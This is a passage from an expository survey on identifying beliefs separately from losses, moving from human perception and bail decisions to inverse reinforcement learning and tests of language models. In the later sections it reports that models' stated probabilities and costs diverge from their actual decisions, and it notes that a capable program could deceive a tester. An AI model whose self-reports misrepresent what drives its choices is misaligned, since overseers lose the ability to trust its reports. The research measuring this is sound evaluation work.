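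Telling her what each error costs in money is not quite enough, because she may also find errors embarrassing. Suppose that she loses $f$ cents for a false alarm and $m$ cents for a miss, and that the embarrassment is as bad as losing another $k_F$ or $k_M$ cents. Her criterion is then

$$\beta=\frac{\pi(N)}{\pi(S)}\times\frac{f+k_F}{m+k_M}.$$

The psychologist can vary the two payments separately.

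| Cents lost for a false alarm | Cents lost for a miss | Measured criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.25 |

The criterion rises by 1.5 for every 2 cents added to the price of a false alarm. The line through the first three rows reaches zero at minus 2 cents, so $k_F$ is 2 cents. Doubling the price of a miss halves the criterion, so $k_M$ is zero. The payoff ratio in the first row is therefore $4/4=1$, and her prior odds against a tone are three to one.

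The calculation separates belief from loss because a cent gives the psychologist a unit of loss that she can add in either state. It assumes that a cent is worth the same to the listener whether or not there was a tone, which was untrue of Flores's yen but seems safe here. It also assumes that nothing else changes with the payments. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* mentions that people may encode what they perceive in a way that suits their current objective, so a listener who stands to lose more might hear better. The psychologist could detect this change in this task, because she can estimate both $d$ and $\beta$ from hits and false alarms together.

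### Costs in aiming and timing

In many movements, error is a matter of degree, so the researcher has to find the shape of the whole loss function. In 2004, Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert estimated a loss function for a movement task by imposing distributions of error on the participants.

A simple target game shows why this can work. The experimenter moves 30% of a player's shots 10 millimetres to the right and leaves the rest alone. The player can compensate by aiming to the left. If his loss is the squared error, he should aim 3 millimetres left, so that his average error is zero. If it is the absolute error, he should aim straight at the target, since most shots will then hit it exactly. If it is the absolute error raised to the power 1.5, he should aim about 1.6 millimetres left. The experimenter can therefore infer from the player's aim how heavily he counts large errors compared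 with small ones.

This inference holds only if the player knows how often his shots will move. A player who uses squared error, but thinks that the experimenter moves only 16% of the shots, would also aim 1.6 millimetres left. Experimenters therefore give people long practice, though practice doesn't guarantee that they learn the distribution. Natsume, Roach and Miyazaki (2025), in *Concomitant motor responses facilitate the acquisition of multiple prior distributions*, asked people to learn two distributions of time intervals. Some people always responded with one hand, while others added the second hand for one of the two distributions, which helped them learn both. In a follow-up with 60 people, *Concomitant motor responses facilitate the acquisition of multiple timing priors*, each person completed 640 trials, with intervals averaging 750 milliseconds for one colour of stimulus and 1,500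 for another. For both colours, the task was to press a button just as the last of three stimuli appeared. Such experiments vary the prior and keep the stated goal fixed, but a researcher who assumes that everyone has learned the right prior for each colour could mistake slow learning for an unusual loss function.

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, credit Körding and Wolpert with showing that a loss shaped like an upside-down bell curve describes human movements quite well. Under this loss, the penalty grows roughly as the square of the error when errors are small, and is about the same for all very large errors. Acerbi et al. also add a third unknown to the algebra of rescaling, the likelihood a person uses, because she may misjudge how noisy her senses are. Multiplying the prior, the likelihood and the loss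 each by a function of the state leaves her behaviour unchanged whenever the product of the three functions is constant.

They therefore used simulations to test which parts of such a model a researcher could recover in practice. Their simulated person sees two flashes and tries to reproduce the interval between them with a mouse click. They gave this person a known prior, loss and noise level, and calculated how well other values would explain the same responses. They then compared how accurately four designs recovered the prior for short intervals, between 494 and 847 milliseconds.

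| Design | Probability that it recovers the prior best |
|---|---|
| 500 trials with short intervals and 500 with long ones | 0.06 |
| 1,000 trials with short intervals only | 0.13 |
| As in the first design, but with feedback that makes all but very small errors equally bad | 0.02 |
| As in the first design, but with the noise in hand movements measured separately | 0.79 |

In the first design, the recovered prior had roughly the right mean but was too narrow. The responses did not clearly separate noise in perceiving the interval from noise in moving the hand, and only the perceptual noise affects how much weight a person gives to her prior. Doubling the number of trials with short intervals helped little. Measuring the movement noise in a separate experiment removed most of the problem.

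The width of the loss function was hard to recover, and Acerbi and colleagues suggest that earlier claims about the loss people use in timing tasks may need to be re-examined. In a second simulation, of people judging speed, the method recovered both the noise and a prior that favours slow speeds fairly reliably. Both simulations assume that the loss depends only on the difference between the estimate and the truth, measured on the person's internal scale of time or speed. The model excludes a person who cares more about errors at high speeds, so the speed result doesn't show that an experiment could distinguish such a person from someone with a different prior.

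Extra measurements can also narrow down the noise when people combine two senses. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* includes tasks in which people locate a sound or a light on its own. The researchers use these tasks to limit the possible priors and noise for each sense before modelling judgements that involve both.

### What people count as a cost

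Researchers often assume squared error because it makes the mathematics easy, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects' masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task* compared squared error, absolute error and a loss that treats every miss alike, using a task in which people pressed a button for longer or shorter times to send a simulated puck towards a target. Squared error fitted best.

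All three of those functions treat overshooting and undershooting alike. *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2026), a conference abstract, reanalysed several published experiments with a wider range of functions. Asymmetric functions always described the data better than squared error, and most of these included a cost for the effort of moving. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since squared error can be the best of three symmetric functions and still fit worse than an asymmetric one. In most of the tasks, people's priors matched the actual distribution of stimuli well.

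A psychologist who tries to fix the loss by paying for accuracy also has to account for effort. *Optimal Compensation for Temporal Uncertainty in Movement Planning* distinguishes the rewards and penalties that an experimenter sets from costs internal to the movement, such as the time it takes. A person who stops short of a target may have a prior that favors nearer targets, or she may dislike reaching far.

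According to Niehues and colleagues, data at several levels of perceptual uncertainty can separate these two explanations. To see why, let Novak reach for targets at an average distance of 10 centimetres. She knows this average, and her dislike of effort makes her stop 1 centimetre short of her best estimate. When she sees the target clearly, her estimate gives a weight of 0.8 to what she sees and 0.2 to her prior mean, so for an observed distance $y$ she reaches

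$$0.8y+0.2\times10-1=0.8y+1.$$

Owens doesn't mind effort but expects targets at 5 centimetres. With the same weights he reaches $0.8y+0.2\times5=0.8y+1$, the same as Novak. If the experimenter blurs the target so that both weights become 0.5, Novak reaches $0.5y+4$ and Owens $0.5y+2.5$. The blur gives the prior more weight but doesn't change the cost of effort.

Blurring the target would not distinguish every pair of people. The river forecasters Diaz and Evans, who differ only by rescaling, agree however noisy the instrument is. Varying the noise therefore separates a prior from a loss function only if the researcher has excluded losses that weight some states more heavily than others. Excluding them seems reasonable for an arm movement of a few centimetres, but it would not be for a flood forecast.

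### Switching between pairs that demand the same behaviour

A person may not have a separate prior and loss even when a Bayesian model predicts her behaviour perfectly. Schutt, Yoo and colleagues (2023) note that people can perform almost optimally without carrying out a full Bayesian calculation. Someone who has practised a game for an hour may have learned by trial and error what to do in each situation, without learning how common each situation is or how bad each mistake is.

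Earlier experiments had varied both the prior and the loss function. Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar (2012), in *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing*, asked people to reproduce time intervals drawn from simple, lopsided and two-peaked distributions, and also changed how the feedback scored their errors. People who adapt to such changes could be updating a prior and a loss function, or they could be adjusting their responses directly until their scores improve.

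To distinguish these explanations, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, used the fact that different pairs of prior and cost can require exactly the same behaviour. They switched people from one such pair to another. They call these pairs metamers, the vision-science term for lights of different composition that look the same.

A person who learns only by trial and error has no reason to change anything after the switch, since her old responses are still the best ones. A person who keeps a separate prior and cost has to learn two new things, and she may learn one before the other. Suppose Evans, whose prior has a mean of 4.5 metres and whose loss is squared error, moves to a river described by Diaz's prior, with a mean of 4 metres, and is paid according to Diaz's loss. When the instrument indicates 6 metres, the best forecast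 is 5.25 metres both before and after the move. If Evans learns the new prior first and still uses his old loss, he will forecast 5 metres. If he learns the new loss first, he will forecast 5.5 metres. Either way, his forecasts will get worse before they return to 5.25 metres.

Sohn and Jazayeri tried the method on two tasks that researchers had previously explained with Bayesian models. The results supported the Bayesian account in an interval timing task, but not in a visuomotor rotation task, where people must compensate for a cursor that moves at an angle to their hand. Researchers could not have found this difference from well-practised behaviour alone, because both accounts predict the same responses once people have finished learning.

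The timing result suggests that people in that task kept track of the prior and the loss function separately, since otherwise a switch that left the best responses unchanged would have made no difference to them. The negative result in the rotation task is harder to interpret. People may have had no separate prior and loss function there, but they would also have shown no disturbance if they had learned both at the same speed. The experimenters chose the priors and loss functions in both tasks, so the method can show whether people use two components, but not which prior or loss function they bring from ordinary life.

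### Prejudice, mistaken beliefs and insurance

Outside the laboratory, researchers don't set the payoffs. *Computational elements of natural vision* gives the example of a walker on rough ground weighing the harm from tripping against the energy a safer step would take. Economists who study hiring, insurance and courts have the same difficulty, and often have only records of what people did.

Aislinn Bohren, Kareem Haggag, Alex Imas and Devin Pope have studied how to tell inaccurate beliefs from prejudice. An employer might offer workers from one group $2 an hour less than others because he thinks they produce less, or because he dislikes employing them. Suppose they actually produce 50 cents an hour less. A researcher who assumes the employer knows this will attribute the other $1.50 to prejudice. But if the employer wrongly believes the difference is $2, his beliefs explain the whole gap.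 The wage offers are the same in both cases, but the remedies differ, because accurate information might correct a false belief but wouldn't remove a dislike.

The researcher could ask the employer how much he thinks each group produces. The part of the wage gap that his answer doesn't explain would measure his dislike, provided that he reports the belief he acts on. But a prejudiced employer has a reason to exaggerate the difference in output. The researcher could instead tell him the true figures and see whether the gap shrinks to 50 cents. That test works only if he believes the figures and hearing them doesn't change how much he dislikes the group. If the gap stays at 2 dollars, he may be prejudiced or he may distrust the researcher.

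Studies of insurance often avoid the problem by assuming what customers believe. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2025) mentions several that estimate risk aversion by assuming that customers expect claims as often as claims occur in the data. Take a customer who pays 60 dollars to insure against a loss of 1,000 dollars that happens to 4% of people like her. On that assumption, her expected loss is 40 dollars, and she pays the other 20 because she dislikes risk. But if she thinks her chance of a loss is 6%, her expected loss is 60 dollars, and she may not mind risk at all.

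### Judges and bail

Ashesh Rambachan's 2024 work on prediction mistakes deals with decisions such as bail, where a judge has to predict whether a defendant will reoffend if released. A judge who releases too many dangerous people may be bad at predicting, or may consider detaining harmless people worse than others do.

Doval and colleagues consider an analyst who knows only how often the judge grants bail. Without further restrictions, some combination of prior and utility always explains the judge's choices, so they don't ask whether one exists. The analyst can choose a prior and a utility that make the judge indifferent between releasing and detaining. This pair fits any frequency of release, even if the judge has learned nothing about the defendants, because an indifferent judge may do either as often as she likes.

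The frequencies become informative once the analyst knows the losses. Suppose that the judge considers it 7/3 times as bad to release someone who reoffends as to detain someone who wouldn't have. She should then release people whose risk is below 0.3 and detain those whose risk is above it. If she releases 60% of defendants, their average risk in her eyes lies between 0 and 0.3, and that of the other 40% lies between 0.3 and 1. Her posteriors must average to her prior, so her prior probability that a defendant would reoffend lies between

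$$0.6\times0+0.4\times0.3=0.12\quad\text{and}\quad0.6\times0.3+0.4\times1=0.58.$$

Doval and colleagues extend this calculation to more states and actions. They show that for each utility function, a finite list of inequalities describes exactly which priors fit.

The analyst can also reason from the prior to the losses. If the judge correctly believes that 10% of defendants would reoffend, the 40% she detains can't have an average risk above 0.25. She must therefore be willing to detain someone with a risk of 0.25 or less, which means she considers a wrong release at least three times as bad as a wrong detention. An analyst who is sure that the judge's ratio is below three can conclude that the judge's prior is wrong or that she doesn't choose as the theory says.

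To show that a judge makes mistakes without specifying her losses, a researcher needs another restriction. For example, the researcher could assume that some characteristic of the defendants, such as age, helps to predict reoffending but doesn't affect how bad the judge considers each error. The judge should then apply the same risk threshold to young and old. Suppose that 35% of the young defendants she releases reoffend, and that 20% of the old defendants she detains would have done so. If her predictions were right on average, her threshold would have to be at least 0.35 for the young and at most 0.20 for the old. No single threshold meets both conditions, whatever private information she has about each defendant, so she must be making mistakes about risk.

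The second figure is hard to obtain, because nobody sees what a detained person would have done on bail. Comparing judges can help if the court assigns cases at random. If a lenient judge releases every old defendant and 12% of them reoffend, while a stricter judge releases half and 4% of those reoffend, the half she detains would have reoffended at a rate of 20%.

The conclusion still depends on the restriction about age. If the judge thinks that jail does more harm to young people, she may knowingly accept a higher risk when she releases them. She would then have two thresholds, and the same recorded decisions would not be mistakes. An experimenter could test this by giving her hypothetical cases, like those put to Aumann's husband, that state the risk of reoffending and differ only in age. Court records don't allow that comparison, because the judge estimates each real defendant's risk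 herself.

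## Inferring what a learned system believes and wants from its behaviour

A researcher can give a computer program the same case a thousand times, resetting it after each answer and changing one detail at a time, whereas a court sees each defendant only once. This should make it easier to infer what the program treats as likely and what it treats as bad. But the researcher can't use payments to set the program's losses, as psychologists do with people, because money has no value to a program.

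Much of the work on this problem concerns programs that act over many steps. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it more reward, a number received after each action. Reward is a kind of utility spread over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the idea to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. In the basic form of the problem, the observer knows how the environment works and sees a policy that is optimal in it. A policy assigns an action to each situation, or "state", much as a decision rule assigns an act to each body of data. Unlike the unknown states in Bayesian decision theory, these states are usually visible to the program.

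### Many rewards for one policy

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any record. Doubling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, also leaves the best policy unchanged. A less obvious change gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, which the program receives on arriving and pays back on leaving:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Here action $a$ leads from situation $s$ to $s'$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Over a long run, each receipt cancels the next payment, and the additions come to

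$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

This depends only on where the program started. It has the same effect as the constant $b_i$ in state-by-state rescaling, which is added to the decision-maker's loss whatever she does.

Suppose a hospital robot is in a lift with two buttons. The left button takes it to the laundry and the right one to the pharmacy, and it always presses left. Its reward function might give 1 point for being in the laundry, or it might give $\gamma$ points for pressing the left button and nothing for being in any particular place. These two reward functions differ only by potential shaping, with $\Phi$ equal to 1 in the laundry and 0 elsewhere, so no record of the robot's behaviour in this lift can distinguish them. If an electrician swaps the wires, however, the robot should press right if it wants to reach the laundry, but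 keep pressing left if it wants to press the left button.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out how much ambiguity about a reward function remains with several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between whole runs. Some ambiguity can remain even with infinite data. Whether it does any harm depends on how the reward function is used. Either of the robot's reward functions would work for training another robot for the same lift, but the one that rewards the button would fail in a building with different wiring.

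A change in the environment can also remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study programs that choose partly at random but favour better actions. For such a program, the reward satisfies

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the program takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $T$ gives the probability of each situation that could follow, $\lambda$ measures the randomness of the policy, and $V(s)$ is the long-run value of being in $s$. An observer who knows $\pi$, $T$, $\lambda$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ can choose any values for $V$ and find a reward function $R$ that fits the behaviour. If she also has a record from a second program with the same reward function but a different $T$ or $\gamma$, both records must yield the same $R$.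 With 10 situations and 4 actions, that gives 40 equations for 20 unknowns, since each program has 10 values of $V$. If the actions have sufficiently varied effects in the two environments, the equations determine the reward function except for an additive constant.

### When the program may be wrong about the world

After the electrician has swapped the wires, the robot keeps pressing left. It may have wanted to press that button all along, or it may want to reach the laundry and not know that the wiring has changed. Comparing its behaviour across environments shows what it wants only if its beliefs about each environment are correct. Economists made a similar assumption when they supposed that insurance customers correctly estimate how often claims occur.

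False beliefs also create ambiguity when nothing has changed. Suppose the robot takes a ramp instead of the lift whenever the ramp is less than three minutes slower. It may believe the lift has a 10% chance of sticking and treat sticking as equivalent to losing 30 minutes, or believe the chance is 30% and treat sticking as equivalent to losing 10 minutes. Both give an expected loss of three minutes, so they lead to the same choices.

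Reddy and colleagues (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied how to infer an agent's beliefs about dynamics, meaning its beliefs about what each action leads to. If an observer knows that the robot is trying to reach the laundry and sees it press the wrong button, she can infer that it is mistaken about the wiring. If she doesn't know the goal, she has to estimate the goal and the belief together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a way to do this. The observer gives each combination of goal and starting conditions a prior weight, then multiplies that weight by the probability that someone with that goal would have taken each observed action.

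This calculation always produces an answer, but the observations may have no effect on it. If two combinations predict the same actions, every observation multiplies both weights by the same factor. If an observer starts out thinking the robot is three times as likely to be ignorant as to like the left button, a thousand presses won't change that ratio. The paper avoids part of this problem by assuming that the person being observed knows the environment perfectly.

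Later research has addressed such assumptions more openly. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study what goes wrong when the observer has a false model of how rewards lead to behaviour, and the ambiguity that remains when the model is right. They consider it practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture how people's preferences relate to their behaviour. A related paper, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), counts the environment's dynamics as part of the observer's model of behaviour. So before the observer can infer the robot's reward, she has to assume something about what the robot believes the wiring to be.

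### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

A woman loses most of her chess games. She may be a bad player who wants to win, or a rather good one who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that simplicity does not favour the first explanation, though an observer would naturally choose it, perhaps because it seems simpler.

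A person can be described by a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all her biases, limitations and false beliefs, so a prior is only one part of it. Suppose an observer already knows her whole policy and environment, so further observation can't help. Without restrictions on the planner, every reward function still fits, because some planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is.

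Armstrong and Mindermann then ask whether the observer could choose the simplest pair, meaning the one whose description can be produced by the shortest computer program. Three strange pairs are very simple by this measure.

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and moves out of habit |
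| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move she would make, 0 for any other | She wants to make exactly the moves she makes |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move she would make, 0 for any other | She wants to avoid exactly the moves she makes |

For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward reproduces her policy. The shortest program for a pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three pairs in the table needs only the policy and a few extra lines, so each is close to the minimum length.

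A realistic explanation of a person's behaviour must also specify how strong each of her biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the explanation would have to give its size for each. They argue that a realistic explanation contains more information than the policy itself, since people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about which behaviour is rational.

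One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in short programs.

They also conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, and they argue for this but do not prove it. There is some reason to doubt it. If the woman's moves really come from a wish to win and a faulty method of choosing moves, the shortest program for her policy may work by calculating what that wish and that method produce. The realistic explanation would then be about as short as the strange ones, but simplicity would still not single it out. Their example of reversal holds whether or not the conjecture is true. Anyone who has written down a planner and a reward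 can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back. The new pair predicts the same moves and is almost as short, but it attributes the opposite wishes to her.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. One such assumption is that a person maximises expected utility. This rules out the possibility that a chess player always does the opposite of what she wants, but not the possibility that she wants to make exactly the moves she makes. To rule out the second, the observer also has to restrict what the reward may depend on.

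### How much a realistic number of choices reveals

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, makes both kinds of assumption and asks how much an observer can then learn. In his model, the utility of a consequence doesn't depend on the option that leads to it. The worst consequence has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Option $r$ leads to consequence $k$ with subjective probability $\psi_{rk}$, and its expected utility is

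$$\eta_r=\sum_k\psi_{rk}\,v_k.$$

The chance of choosing it is

$$P(r)=\frac{e^{\alpha\eta_r}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha\eta_j}},$$

where the sum covers the available options. The number $\alpha$ measures how closely choices follow expected utility. If it is zero, all options are equally likely, and as it grows, the best option becomes almost certain. With $\alpha=20$, an option whose expected utility is 0.1 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely.

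The model calculates each probability $\psi_{rk}$ from measured features of the option and a set of unknown weights shared by all options, rather than treating each one as a separate unknown.

The utilities here are the same in every state, so they can't be rescaled state by state, but beliefs and utilities can still compensate for each other. If three consequences have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the chooser gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the expected utility is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the middle utility is 0.25 and the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Using the same weights for every option makes exact compensation harder, but Helzner finds that approximate compensation is enough to leave the observer with very little information.

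Helzner tested this with simulated choosers whose beliefs, utilities and $\alpha$ he knew. The 90% interval for $\alpha$ contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulations, which matches the expected rate. The intervals for beliefs and utilities were also reliable, but they were wide, and errors in the two were correlated. Helzner does not claim that beliefs and utilities are strictly unidentifiable. With this design, the choices could in principle determine the belief weights locally, apart from a shift that doesn't affect the probabilities, but in practice there were too few choices.

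The expected utility of a lottery with known chances doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, so enough different lotteries identify the utilities. Choices with known chances should therefore help, as they did in Anscombe and Aumann's theory. But in 100 simulations by Helzner, replacing 25 of 50 choices under uncertainty with choices with known chances narrowed the intervals for the utilities by only about 0.8% and hardly changed the average error. By contrast, doubling the number of choices under uncertainty from 25 to 50 reduced the error in $\alpha$ by 27%.

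The gain was small partly because the simulated choosers were erratic, with a typical $\alpha$ of about 1. Suppose an observer wants to know whether the middle consequence is worth more than 0.5, and offers a choice between getting it for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. If it is worth 0.7, a chooser with an $\alpha$ of 1 takes the certain option only 55% of the time, and the observer needs about 400 such choices to distinguish this reliably from chance. A chooser with an $\alpha$ of 20 takes it 98% of the time, so a handful of choices would be enough. Helzner also did not use the most informative lotteries, which he suggests adding in future work.

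He also applied the model to two language models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both companies have since released several newer generations. In one task, the models chose which of several insurance claims to investigate. In the other, they chose among gambles on urns, some with partly unknown contents. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five temperature settings. A higher temperature makes a language model's output more random, so one might expect it to lower $\alpha$.

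| Model and task | Change in $\alpha$ per unit of temperature | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 |

The temperature effect appears for GPT-4o in both tasks and for Claude in neither. Temperature may still affect Claude. Helzner calculates that, in the insurance task, the study could reliably detect only changes of about 36 per unit or more, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

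The results also concern only $\alpha$, and we can infer almost nothing from them about what either model believed or valued. These tasks involved 64 or 96 free belief weights, but the choices could supply at most 29 independent comparisons of expected utility, so the belief weights are unidentifiable however many choices the language models make. An aversion to unknown urns could also be mistaken for pessimistic beliefs about them.

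Some of the urns had known contents, but Helzner's model treated the probabilities for every gamble as unknown beliefs. His estimates of $\alpha$ for individual temperatures lie between about 50 and 110, far above those of the simulated choosers. He warns against comparing $\alpha$ across designs, but if language models choose as consistently as these estimates suggest, an analysis that used the known probabilities might reveal much more about their utilities than the 0.8% suggests.

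### Recovering beliefs when the goal is known

An observer can infer much more about what a program believes if she can assign it goals. Richens and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that she can recover a model of the environment from the policy of a sufficiently capable program. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, and that the program can fully observe them and get from any one to any other. They also assume that the program achieves a wide range of goals, including ones that require long sequences of steps, nearly as often as the best possible policy.

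To see how such a proof can work, suppose the hospital lift is unreliable and the observer wants to know how often the robot expects the left button to take it to the laundry. She has the robot press the button ten times, with the goal of correctly declaring beforehand whether it will arrive more than $k$ times or at most $k$ times. If it declares "more than 6" when $k$ is 6, but "at most 7" when $k$ is 7, it is acting on a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred presses, the range is only about 0.01 wide.

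This resembles Savage's method for finding which event someone thinks more likely, with success at the goal as the prize. It therefore needs the same assumption, that the prize is worth the same however the robot wins it. If the robot valued success twice as much when it arrived often, and its real probability was 0.7, it would declare "more than 7" when $k$ is 7, and the observer would infer a probability of about 0.8. Richens and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the program pursues only the assigned goal.

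Because they assume near-optimal success, the recovered model must also be close to the truth. The theorem gives no such guarantee for a program with mistaken beliefs, which is often the kind an observer most wants to understand. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) later extended the result to the conditions named in its title.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can predict about a program's behaviour when its environment changes. They assume that a model of the world guides the program's behaviour, and that the observer has seen the program act in one environment. In part of their proof, they construct a model that fits all the observations but assigns unobserved outcomes the worst value under one new condition and the best value under another.

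The same reasoning applies to a robot that uses a side gate. The gate is open on 60% of days, and on those days the robot arrives on time 90% of the time. Staff now decide to keep it open every day. The record doesn't show how often the robot expects to arrive on time using the gate on days when it would previously have been closed, perhaps because of bad weather. Its expected success rate with the gate always open could be anywhere from $0.6\times0.9=0.54$ to $0.54+0.4=0.94$. If another route succeeds 70% of the time, the observer can't tell which route the robot will take, even though she knows that it wants to arrive on time.

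### Asking language models for their probabilities

A language model can also report a probability in words. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such reports describe the beliefs behind the model's decisions. The study gave language models medical cases and asked for the probability of a disease. It asked them separately to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer, so that the reported probability could not influence the choice.

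If a model's stated probability contains all the model's information about the disease, its decision should add no further information about whether the patient is ill. Its decisions should also shift towards diagnosis as the stated probability rises. Both predictions can be tested without knowing the losses. The researchers tested them on four models from 2025 (GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout) in four areas of medicine.

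All 16 combinations failed the first test. Predicting the disease from the model's decision and its stated probability, rather than from the probability alone, reduced the error by an average of 15% for Llama and by 5 to 6% for the others. The decisions therefore contained information about the disease that the stated probabilities lacked, though for the stronger models the difference was small. On the second test, nine combinations shifted clearly in the right direction, six were consistent with a weak shift in that direction, and one shifted in the wrong direction.

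Passing both tests would not prove that a model reports its beliefs. Yamin and colleagues compare passing to failing to disprove the report, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated program could deceive the tester. An entirely systematic distortion would also pass. For example, if Dr Adams reported the probabilities that would justify her decisions under equal losses, her reports would still contain all her information and rise with her beliefs.

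This matters when researchers use the reports to calculate losses. In a second paper, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin and colleagues took the stated probabilities as beliefs and estimated the loss each model assigns to a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral. They also asked the models to state these losses. The table gives the percentage of decisions that match each set of losses.

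| Model | Costs the model states | Costs estimated from its decisions | Estimated costs when the prompt gives the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24 | 82 | 90 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58 | 75 | 99 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 55 | 61 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 73 | 99 |

The estimated costs have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the decisions they were meant to explain. But the researchers could adjust only two ratios, so this advantage probably doesn't account for the large gaps. The models' stated losses are a poor guide to what they do. The researchers also checked that random errors in the stated probabilities, averaging about 10%, would change the cost ratios by no more than 2.5%. But a systematic distortion like Adams's would make a ratio of nine look like a ratio of one.

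The last column points to a different problem. If beliefs and losses were separate inside these models, supplying the true probability should change only the beliefs. Yamin and colleagues used that assumption to predict how much each model's decisions would improve, and their predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). When they allowed the losses to change as well, the correlation rose to 0.75. When given the probability, the models deferred less, as if deferring now carried a greater loss. An observer who supplies a probability to hold belief fixed may therefore change the losses she is trying to measure.

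*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, finding that capable models' stated probabilities are highly informative about their behaviour. Weaker models applied different thresholds for action when the researchers reworded the same decision, but their actions under all the wordings varied as though they depended on some common degree of belief. The paper treats stated probabilities as a useful indication of the direction of a model's belief, but doesn't assume that the model first forms the stated number and then applies a decision rule to it.

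Researchers can look for evidence about utilities in the same way, by asking for choices between outcomes that involve no uncertainty. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven language models' choices of this kind predicted their other such choices with an average accuracy of 94%. Beliefs about chances play little part in these comparisons, so the fitted utilities might be the missing factor in the product of probability and utility. But the paper's title points to a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, and an observer can combine a utility from one setting with decisions from another only if the same utility governs both.

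### Looking inside the program

A program's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, seem to offer evidence of its beliefs and wants that doesn't depend on its behaviour. Richens and colleagues argue that the activations of any sufficiently capable and general goal-directed program must encode a model of the world, since its policy is a function of them. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the program stores its probabilities separately from its losses, because it could choose well while storing only their product.

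Researchers often read activations by training a probe, a simple statistical model that uses them to predict something, such as whether a sentence is true. Yamin and colleagues point out that this training requires labels from outside the program, so the result is hard to interpret as the program's own belief. Suppose a program acts as though 10% of patients have a disease when 50% do. A standard probe trained on the patients' true diagnoses would learn to give an average probability of 50%, which is the true rate of disease rather than the rate the program acts on.

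Changing the activations would be more informative than reading them. A researcher could alter those that seem to represent the probability of disease and see whether the program's decisions change under several sets of losses. To assign numerical values to that probability, she would have to state the losses and rely on the program to adopt them. When Yamin and colleagues told their models what loss to assign to each error, the implied losses usually moved in the right direction but often fell short of the target or overshot it. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, they moved in the wrong direction in a quarter of the settings.

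## Setting the training objective of a learned system

A trained system's decisions depend on both the loss function its designers wrote down and other things they set, such as the mix of training examples. Changing the mix can have the same effect on those decisions as changing the loss function, so designers who know the loss function may still have trouble separating it from the system's beliefs.

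### Class frequencies and error costs

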